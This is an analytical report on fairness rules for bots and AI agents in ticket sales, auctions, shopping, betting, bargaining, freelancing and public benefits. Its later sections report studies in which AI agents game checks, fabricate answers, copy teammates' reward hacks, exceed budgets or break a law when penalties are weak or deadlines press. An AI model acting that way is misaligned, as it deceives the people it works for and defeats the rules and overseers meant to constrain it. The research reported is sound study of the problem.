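| Ticket sales | Punish people who get round purchase limits | A fan's place in the queue |
| Auctions | Extend the auction after a late bid | The price the seller receives |
| Online shops | Let the shop refuse AI agents | The platform's control |
| Online shops | Let customers send the agent they prefer | The customer's choice |
| Prediction markets | Admit bots and forbid manipulation | The accuracy of the price |

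### How 250 accounts beat a limit of four

Tickets for popular concerts often cost less than the keenest fans would pay, partly because artists want ordinary fans to be able to come. Anyone who buys at that price can resell for more and keep the difference. Sellers therefore limit how many tickets each customer may buy and make customers wait in an online queue.

A purchasing bot can join the queue the moment it opens, complete the forms faster than a person, and keep checking for tickets that other customers release. Brokers also have to make one buyer look like many, so they use separate accounts and card numbers, and proxy services that make requests from one office seem to come from different places. A SIM bank, which holds many phone SIM cards, lets one person receive the codes that a site texts to its customers.

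Suppose a venue sells 1,000 tickets, limits each customer to four, and puts the queue in random order. A thousand fans each want four tickets. A broker with one account has about a one-in-four chance of getting any, and can't get more than four. With 250 accounts, the broker holds a fifth of the 1,250 places in the queue and can expect about 200 tickets, though no account exceeds the limit. Each fan's chance falls from 25% to 20%.

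The random order makes speed useless but doesn't limit how many accounts a buyer can use. If the seller instead served customers in order of arrival, a fast enough bot could use the same 250 accounts to buy every ticket.

Identity checks help by making accounts more expensive. If each account costs $20 to set up, the broker spends $5,000 on 250 accounts to get 200 tickets, or $25 a ticket. But if the accounts last for ten concerts, the cost falls to $2.50 a ticket. The seller therefore has to keep finding and closing the broker's accounts as well as checking new ones.

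### The BOTS Act and people who say they used no bots

The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, bans circumventing the security measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or queue order. It also bans people from selling tickets that they know, or should know, were obtained this way. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) didn't bring its first case under the act until 2021, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC Brings First BOTS Act Case Against Online Ticket Brokers*. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the White House ordered the FTC in March 2025 to make enforcement a priority.

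That August the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, alleging that it had used more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts, some bought from strangers. According to TheWrap's *Feds Sue Maryland Ticket Reseller Over Price-Gouging Scheme for Taylor Swift*, the complaint covered nearly 380,000 tickets over 14 months, which cost about $57 million and resold for about $64 million, a margin of roughly $18 a ticket before other costs. The judge's later opinion gives a smaller total of 107,265 tickets.

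In a separate case, the FTC accused another broker, Elite Events, of getting round the limits for more than 2,400 events. The two complaints describe purchases for three concerts:

| Artist | Limit | Accounts used | Tickets bought | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | 6 | 49 | 273 | 5.6 |
| Bruce Springsteen | 4 | 277 | 1,530 | 5.5 |
| Metallica | 6 | 75 | 277 | 3.7 |

At six tickets each, 49 accounts could have bought 294 Swift tickets, so the broker could have exceeded the limit even if no single account did. At four tickets each, 277 accounts could have bought only 1,108 Springsteen tickets, fewer than alleged. If the allegation is accurate, some accounts went over the limit and Ticketmaster's system allowed it.

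Key Investment Group replied that it had never used bots. PYMNTS quoted its complaint that the FTC had turned a law against "malicious software" into a weapon against legitimate businesses. In April 2026 the US District Court for the District of Maryland refused to dismiss *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026). The judge noted that the act applies to "any person" and that the word "bot" appears only in the act's acronym. People working together could do the same harm as a bot. Senators Marsha Blackburn, who drafted the law, and Ben Ray Luján, who supported it, told the court they had never meant to limit it to bots.

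The Elite Events case shows why the judge's reading is sensible. The FTC alleged that the company employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets through browsers that could run several separate sessions at once. If the law covered only automated purchases, a broker could avoid it by hiring enough people to buy tickets by hand. But under the judge's reading, the law may also cover a fan who opens a second account to buy a seventh ticket.

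The broker also argued that Ticketmaster had encouraged its purchases. The judge left that question for later, because a ruling on a motion to dismiss takes the FTC's allegations as true, but said the act applies no matter how strictly a seller enforces its own limits. The FTC made a similar accusation when it sued Ticketmaster in September 2025. It alleges that Ticketmaster knew brokers were using thousands of accounts, gave them software for managing their tickets, and rejected tougher identity checks as "too effective", according to TicketNews' *FTC Sues Ticketmaster, Says Company Turned a Blind Eye to Bots* (2025). Ticketmaster collects fees on resold tickets too, so it has a financial reason to tolerate the brokers.

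Elite Events settled. The order imposes more than $10.7 million in penalties on the company and its owners, but they have to pay only $300,000, or about $125 for each event in the complaint, because they could not afford the rest. The order also permanently bans them from using multiple accounts to get around limits or paying with cards in other people's names, which may be more useful than the penalties.

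A seller could remove the brokers' profit without any policing by charging what the keenest fans would pay. Brokers can fairly say that they sell to the people who want tickets most, at least as measured by money. But high prices would exclude the fans the artist meant to help. Putting the buyer's name on each ticket protects both the low price and the queue, but the venue then has to check names at the door and refund people who fall ill.

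### Bids in the last five seconds

On eBay, each bidder enters a maximum, and the site raises her bid only as far as needed to keep her in the lead. The winner pays slightly more than the second-highest maximum. On the first day, a bidder can therefore enter the most she is willing to pay and do nothing further. Many people instead wait until the last seconds to bid, and some use sniping software to place the bid for them.

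Suppose Dana would pay up to $100 for a camera. Evan has entered a maximum of $60 but would go up to $90 if someone outbid him. If Dana enters $100 on Tuesday, Evan raises his maximum to $90, and she pays about $91. If her software enters $100 five seconds before the auction ends, Evan has no time to respond, so she pays about $61 and the seller receives $30 less.

Amazon used to run auctions with a different closing rule from eBay's: if anyone bid in the last ten minutes, the auction continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. The economists Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels compared the two sites in a 2002 study. Late bids were much more common on eBay, where experienced users bid later than beginners. On Amazon, experienced users bid earlier. The sites differed in other ways, so the comparison alone could not prove that the closing rule caused the difference. Roth and Ockenfels later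 ran laboratory auctions under each rule with Dan Ariely, and found that the difference in rules was enough to produce the difference in late bidding.

Changing an auction's rules can do more than banning sniping programs. eBay could hardly tell a sniping program from a person with an accurate clock, and a ban would not remove that person's advantage. Extending the auction after a late bid gives Evan time to respond to either one. The batch auctions that economists proposed for share trading similarly reduce the value of being first, without anyone having to identify the fast traders.

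The drawback of the extension is that bidders can't know when the auction will end. eBay kept its fixed ending and allows sniping, which evidently did not drive its customers away, since eBay long outlasted Amazon's auctions. Evan could also have protected himself, as a concert fan can't, by entering $90 at the start. Dana's late bid would then have cost her $91, and he would have lost only because she valued the camera more.

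### Whether a shop may refuse the customer's agent

Amazon now objects to software that shops on its site for customers, and the dispute is mainly about who controls shopping on the site. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose built-in Assistant can enter a customer's Amazon account and buy things on request. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that it would not authorise such a product. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify the Assistant and block it.

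Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It said Perplexity's agent did not identify itself and broke the site's terms. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports that Amazon also alleged risks to privacy, a worse shopping experience, and extra work filtering out automated views before it charged advertisers. Perplexity replied that Amazon had suffered no real harm. It also argued that the ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

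In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. The court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that the customer's permission made no difference, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the judges considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person", so it was the customer who entered Amazon's computers, and Perplexity probably had not broken the hacking law. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers criminals. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), they wrote that blocking the agent "would impair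 consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On 10 September the court left the decision in place.

The ruling does not settle whether Perplexity is liable under other laws, and it leaves Amazon free to set terms for its own customers. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman compares the case with one that Ticketmaster won in 2007 against RMG, which supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG helped by passing their requests through many internet addresses. Courts may therefore have to examine how much a software company does for its users after supplying the software.

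Amazon has since relied more on contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. The next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon argues that agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. It also says that Muse appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment details.

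Amazon has a stronger case for requiring agents to identify themselves than for being free to refuse them. A shop has good reasons to know whether software is using a customer's account, such as investigating fraud or a mistaken order. But a shop can easily exclude an agent that identifies itself, which gives Perplexity a reason to keep its agent hidden. A rule could address both problems by requiring agents to identify themselves and allowing shops to refuse them only for specific reasons, such as poor security. Amazon would probably resist the limit on refusals. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, places the dispute in a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship, and Amazon has shopping assistants of its own.

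### Bots that bet

Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi let people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 48 cents implies a chance of about 48%. Suppose a contract that pays if a bill passes costs 48 cents and one that pays if it fails costs 49. A program that buys both spends 97 cents and receives $1 either way, so it makes three cents before fees without predicting the outcome.

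Saguillo and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders made about $40 million on Polymarket in a year by exploiting inconsistent prices. This figure is an imperfect measure of bot profits because it includes any gains by people who spotted the inconsistencies themselves and excludes what bots earn in other ways, such as by acting on a match result before a television viewer can cancel an old offer.

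Both sites provide programming interfaces through which customers can send automatic orders, so using a bot does not by itself break the rules. The rules forbid conduct such as manipulation, whether by people or programs. Stock markets take the same approach for similar reasons. When a program buys both contracts in the example, it pushes their prices back towards a total of $1, which helps anyone who reads them as probabilities. A program that takes a viewer's old offer a second after a goal helps other people much less.

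A casual bettor who loses money to a bot may think she is betting against another fan. A notice like the one British poker sites must give about bots would correct that impression at little cost.

### Agents of unequal strength

Bargaining is easier to study than betting because researchers can give the same goods to different agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for 69 of the company's employees, who each had $100 to spend. They listed belongings to sell and told an AI agent what they wanted, and the agents negotiated without consulting the employees. In the binding run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

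Anthropic ran the market four times. In two of the runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or the smaller, weaker Haiku 4.5, and participants did not know which model they had.

| Measure | Estimated effect of having Opus |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating, where 4 is even | 4.05, against 4.06 with Haiku |

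The average price was about $20, so the weaker agent cost its owner roughly 12% or 13% on each trade. In one case, the same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

People mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That sample is too small to rule out a real preference for Opus. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence that people didn't notice, and they make sense because someone who sees a bicycle sell for $38 can't tell that another agent would have got $65.

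Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *The Automated but Risky Game*, which simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and homes. Nine models bargained as both buyers and sellers. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Against a strong agent, buyers with weak agents paid about 2% more than buyers with strong ones, or about $400 on a $20,000 car. Sellers with weak agents gave up a further 5% to 11%.

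Some agents also violated their instructions by spending more than the buyer's budget or selling below cost. Buyers' agents with larger budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts, although they were told to find the lowest price. Those models are now old, but newer ones have lost value through delay. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), OpenAI models including GPT-5.2 bargained in a simulated supply chain and secured about 92% of the possible joint gain, but only about 67% after counting the cost of delay.

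Giving everyone a better model would not necessarily equalise the results. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write the instructions for their own buying and selling agents. Outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and they depended on who had written the instructions. This conflicts with Anthropic's finding about aggressive instructions, though Anthropic tested only one aspect of what people wrote.

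Asking people to approve each step may not help either. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports an experiment in which 243 people, in groups of three, could use an AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. The AI's proposals created more value for the group than people's own did, but people who got them as advice often changed or ignored them. The delegate seemed to do best because nobody altered its offers.

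A shop can protect customers whose agents are weak by charging everyone the same posted price. Neither side then has to work out which model the other is using. The shop and its customers can no longer negotiate a special price, and that loss matters more for a used car than for a book.

Disclosure is harder to recommend without reservation, because people may treat a declared agent worse. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied 2,234 people who bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. At least two players had to agree on a split, and they could leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was a person, so the labels could not reflect any difference in ability.

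In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round. The others left them out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined. People labelled human offered an average of 3.3 points to an opponent labelled human and 2.4 to one labelled AI. The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, and it did not clearly shrink over ten rounds. The players were all in the United States and the game was artificial, so the penalty in real markets may differ. But a law that made shopping agents identify themselves could leave their owners with worse deals wherever the other side can choose its terms.

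## Whether the principles can guide norms for AI agents

FIDE can forbid engines because it runs the tournament, the players want to know who is best, and an arbiter can disqualify players who cheat. When a translator competes with an AI agent for customers, nobody runs the competition, and most customers just want a document they can read.

### What carries over from older rules

Rule-makers have already faced many of the choices that AI agents raise. British gambling guidance distinguishes a program that gambles by itself from a person with an aid, and the same distinction separates an agent that does a job from a freelancer who uses AI. Organisers have capped machine help, held separate events for machines, and admitted bots on condition that customers know about them. Few of these rules depend on how the machine works, so they can apply to an AI agent as easily as to a fixed script.

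The argument against applying these principles to AI agents is that much economic competition has no agreed purpose and no referee. A translator, for example, never agreed to compete with software. She can't keep it out either, because people may be unable to tell who made a finished translation. Customers may also be better off with the software. If she charges $200 and an agent produces a good enough translation for $10, a ban on agents would cost the customer $190 to protect her income. Nobody has cheated her, though her loss of work may be a good reason for the government to help her retrain.

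This objection defeats some principles of fairness but not others. The rule that the tested skill must be the competitor's own makes sense only where somebody wants to test that skill. But an agent that poses as a human translator with a law degree deceives the customer in any market. Outsiders also deserve protection whether or not the competitors have agreed to anything, which is why a trader can't defend spoofing by saying he never promised not to do it. So it is better to work through a rule-maker's choices in order for each case than to ask whether chess or the stock market is the right model for AI agents in general.

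### Bidding for freelance work

Freelance platforms look more like a contest than the open market does. Clients want the best person for the price, and the platform can set rules and close accounts.

On Freelancer.com, workers apply for a job with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) compares coding jobs on the site before and after workers could use language models to write their proposals. Before, a proposal tailored to the job was a sign of ability, because abler workers found it worth the effort. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. After language models arrived, clients gave much less weight to tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

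Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals revealed nothing. Clients hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the weakest fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Clients were hardly worse off, because lower prices made up for weaker workers.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52% after the same site introduced an AI writing tool. Employers turned to work histories instead. These may be a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimated that visible facts such as a worker's reputation on the site explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Relying on work histories also makes it harder for a good newcomer to get a first job.

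A ban on AI-written proposals would be nearly impossible to enforce, and most clients never wanted to test freelancers' writing. The platform has more reason to protect clients' time. Suppose 50 freelancers each apply for ten of the 50 jobs posted in a week. Each client receives ten proposals, and each freelancer can expect to win one job. If agents then apply for every job on every freelancer's behalf, each client receives 50 proposals, but each freelancer can still expect to win only one job. At $1 a proposal, each freelancer's costs rise from $10 to $50. The fee still gives people a reason to skip jobs that don't suit them.

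Upwork, a rival platform, already has rules of this kind. Upwork's *Use bots and other automation properly* says that unapproved automation can lead to warnings, restrictions or bans, and that spamming proposals is forbidden even through an approved connection. In the summer of 2026, Upwork began letting some users connect outside AI agents. The *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, describes three levels of permission. An agent may search and read by itself, but a person must confirm each proposal or message before it is sent, and only the person can sign a contract or move money. Anything an agent writes for other users must carry an AI label. ConductAtlas' *Upwork Privacy Policy* notes that proposals sent through agents also use up Connects, the site's paid credits.

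Platforms should admit bidding agents on roughly these terms, but the client should also know whether a person or an agent will do the work. A short paid test piece would then be a better guide than the proposal, since the client can judge it whoever made it. Clients should be equally open about their own use of agents. In an interview with Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, Upwork's chief executive described clients' agents posting jobs for people, though with little success at that point.

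The verdict would change if clients couldn't judge the work until after paying. This probably varies by trade. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* reports a benchmark in which agents working alone met every criterion on between 4% and 68% of jobs, depending on the category and the model. They did best at web and software development and worst at administrative support, which the article attributes to how easily someone can verify the result. If clients in a category kept discovering faults only after paying, the platform should allow agents to work there only under a named person who checks their work.

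### Applying for a scarce public benefit

Suppose a council has 100 grants for repairing heating systems, and 1,000 households qualify. The council wants to help the households that need it most, however well they fill in the form. In an examiner's terms, need is the construct being assessed. An agent that explains the questions to someone who struggles to read removes an irrelevant difficulty, as a computer reader does in a physics exam.

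The danger is in how the council chooses among the applicants. If it serves them in order of arrival and 200 households have agents that apply within the first minute, those households take all 100 grants and the other 800 get nothing. Giving everyone the same agent wouldn't solve this, because the grants would then go to whoever had the fastest connection. Ranking households by need would be best. Where the council can't measure need precisely enough, it can draw lots, which gives each household a 10% chance. Duplicate applications are easier to stop here than in ticket sales, because the council has to check who lives at each address anyway.

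Agents might also bring in another 500 households that had always qualified but were put off by the form. Everyone's chance would fall to 6.7%, but nobody would have cheated, and the council would have learned how many people need help.

False answers are a more serious problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to complete a set of tasks, one of which was an empty file. The model had information that the checking program tested only the format of each answer. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, detected that the article it was supposed to summarise was missing and made up a summary. An agent that finds the box for a claimant's savings empty could likewise make up a figure, and the claimant might then be accused of fraud.

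The council should therefore allow agents, offer a free one to anyone who wants it, and make each applicant confirm the facts. It should treat a first error as something to correct, and keep a telephone line and a paper form for people who don't want software involved. Someone with a broken boiler can't go to another council, so her agreement to the procedure does very little to justify it. Disclosure also matters less here than in most cases, because the council doesn't need to know whether an agent or a relative filled in the form, provided the answers are true.

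This verdict could be reversed if the effort of applying selects the right people. On Freelancer.com, effort used to indicate ability. If the households that give up on a long form were mainly those that needed the grant least, and the council had no better measure of need, an agent that made applying effortless would move grants away from the neediest. Forms seem more likely to deter people who are ill, overworked or bad at reading, but a council could check this before deciding.

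### Haggling with a person

If Ruth is selling a wardrobe online and a buyer's AI agent writes to her, neither side is trying to find out who bargains better. Ruth can ignore the message or refuse to lower her price, which is the kind of choice a benefit claimant lacks.

People who haggle may normally keep their highest price to themselves but may not lie about facts, and an agent can follow the same rule. It may hide that its owner would pay $90, but it may not falsely claim that an identical wardrobe is on sale nearby for $40. Ruth may still do worse than she would against an ordinary buyer, since the experiments on bargaining agents suggest that people don't notice when the other side has the stronger agent. But she could also have done worse against a person who was good at haggling.

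A newer problem is that agents don't tire of negotiating. If an agent opens negotiations with 40 sellers to buy one wardrobe, and each spends ten minutes replying, the 39 who sell nothing lose six and a half hours between them. That could easily outweigh the $20 the agent's owner saves. A marketplace can cap open negotiations, but it can't easily tell whether an agent's claim about another wardrobe is true. Without a marketplace, Ruth can only stop answering.

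Personal agents should be free to haggle if they identify themselves, tell the truth about facts and honour their deals. If an agent gets a lower price by lying, the marketplace should let the seller cancel the sale.

This verdict depends on buyers' agents competing. Suppose Ruth would accept $50, and three buyers would pay up to $60, $75 and $90. If they bid against one another, she gets a little over $75. If one company's software acts for all three and two of the agents hold back, the third can buy for little more than $50. Evidence that agents held back in this way, whether by design or because they had learned to, would justify banning one company's agents from bargaining for rival buyers of the same item.

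### The duty to say that it is an AI

All three verdicts allow for disclosure, and two depend on it. Europe and California both require disclosure by law, but their requirements are quite different.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The provider that puts the AI system on the market | The person who uses the bot |
| When it applies | Whenever the system deals directly with a person, unless its nature is obvious | When the user means to mislead someone about the bot's identity, and so deceive them about the message, to influence a sale or a vote |
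| What people must learn | That they are dealing with an AI and, for agents, whom it acts for | That it is a bot |

The European duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Houthoff's *AI Act* (2026) explains that a separate law, the AI Omnibus, took effect a week earlier and delayed other parts of the Act. The Omnibus did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

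The requirement to name the person behind an agent comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding. They expressly cover agents that negotiate, buy things or conclude contracts. A provider that can't predict whom its agent will meet must design it to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough. Someone who uses an agent purely for personal purposes has no duty under the EU's AI Act, but the provider must still build in the notice.

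California's law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, has been in force since July 2019 and is much narrower. It applies only to people who intend to deceive, and a user who discloses the bot is not liable. Under the definition quoted in Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), it covers only accounts that are entirely or almost entirely automated. A bill to widen the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee that August. If an agent makes Ruth an honest offer without mentioning that it is software, its owner has probably not broken California's law, because nobody has deceived her about the offer. In Europe, the agent's provider would probably be in breach.

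The European rule does not require a notice on a message that a person has properly reviewed and sent, but the mere possibility of review doesn't count. A freelancer who approves 50 proposals in five minutes spends an average of six seconds on each, which is hard to call proper review. Upwork's terms require the label even when a person has confirmed the text, regardless of how carefully they reviewed it.

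Disclosure also informs only the person whom the agent addresses. A label on a proposal helps the client but not the freelancers whose proposals are now lower in the pile. Even with disclosure, Ruth knows that she is bargaining with an AI but not how good it is. People who label their agents honestly may get worse deals, as players labelled AI did in the experiment on dividing points, so a duty to disclose works only if somebody also catches those who hide their agents. Disclosure is still a useful rule because it protects consent, but the other principles need their own rules.

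### Whether agents keep the rules

Human competitors can at least understand a rule and fear its penalty, but experiments on whether AI agents follow rules have so far had mixed results.

In 2025 Bondarenko and colleagues showed that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, sometimes cheated at chess by exploiting the game's setup. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues considered one artificial game too narrow a test, so they built eight settings, five of which didn't involve coding. In one, a sales agent could meet its quota only by recording invalid sales. Every model they tested broke the spirit of its instructions at least some of the time in most settings. Telling models not to exploit a particular weakness substantially reduced the cheating but didn't end it. Those models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to how often current models cheat.

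Newer models can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments run in November with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

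| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, before seeing any teammate's work | 33% |
| After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged the teammate's cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The second row matters most to anyone who runs a contest. Vaid traced the rise to the sentence about acceptance, an ordinary description of how scoring works that evidently undermined an explicit rule. Of the 68 agents who worked alone and saw that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and not the sentence.

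Cheating also persisted and spread between agents. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. When a record showed one cheat without saying whether it had been accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning.

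Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Capable agents therefore do not inevitably break rules. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models cheat more may depend on the experiment. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only one kind of task, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

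Penalties may not work on agents as organisers expect. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models buy office supplies under an environmental law. The cheapest compliant supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest non-compliant one charged $2,800. Overall, the models obeyed the law between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed when the prompt stated the law as a command and mentioned no fine, but obeyed 34% of the time when the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400.

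Breaking the law saved $2,400, so a fine of the same amount deters a calculating buyer only if inspectors catch every breach. If they catch one in ten, the expected fine is $240. Some people also treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule. An organiser should therefore take away whatever the agent gained, exclude the agent from later rounds, and state the rule to it as a command. The organiser should still publish a list of penalties for the owners, though a capable agent may well find it.

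Deadlines reduced obedience more than fines did. When the law was stated as a neutral fact, the fine was small and the user was in a hurry, no model obeyed more than 9% of the time. Telling the models to follow the law whatever the user asked fully restored obedience in only one of them. Most of these were cheaper models that companies can run themselves, and the strongest current ones might do better. But contests nearly always have deadlines, so organisers should test agents under time pressure before relying on them to obey.

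### Who answers for a breach

Existing rules differ on who is responsible for an AI agent. Upwork holds users responsible for everything their agents do. Europe's disclosure duty falls on the provider, and California's on the person using the bot. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity treated the shopping assistant as the customer's tool.

The rules are more consistent if they separate undoing a result from punishing someone for it. Suppose Maya tells her agent to bid for design work and obey the site's rules, but the agent invents a qualification for her. The site should cancel any contract the agent wins, even though Maya did nothing wrong, just as a runner in an unapproved shoe loses the result. Otherwise users would profit from not checking what their agents do. The site should ban or fine her only if she was at fault, for example because she told the agent to write whatever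 would win or ignored earlier warnings.

If an agent invents qualifications for thousands of customers after being told not to, the company that operates it is probably at fault. That holds even if the operator built the agent on another developer's model, because the operator chose the model. Suspending the agent across the site would work better than punishing its customers one at a time. Okamoto and colleagues found that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would obey, so an operator has to test the agent in the job it will do. The developer should be held responsible if it concealed a known fault or made promises that went beyond what it had tested.

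The organiser can also be at fault. A platform that accepts invented qualifications without checking them, and shows other agents which bids succeeded, has created something like Vaid's shared record. It should hide a cheat from other agents as soon as it finds one, although nobody has yet tested whether this stops cheating from spreading.

Violations by AI agents may be easier to prove than cheating in chess, because an agent can leave a log of what it read, wrote and did. In 96% of the 6,743 violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified, the agent mentioned the law in its stated reasoning before breaking it. In the other 4% it did not, and a model's written reasoning can omit the real cause of its behaviour, so organisers should also examine what the agent did. The user or operator usually holds the log and may prefer not to share it. Organisers can require access to the log as a condition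 of entry and treat refusal as a breach in itself, as FIDE does when a player refuses a search.
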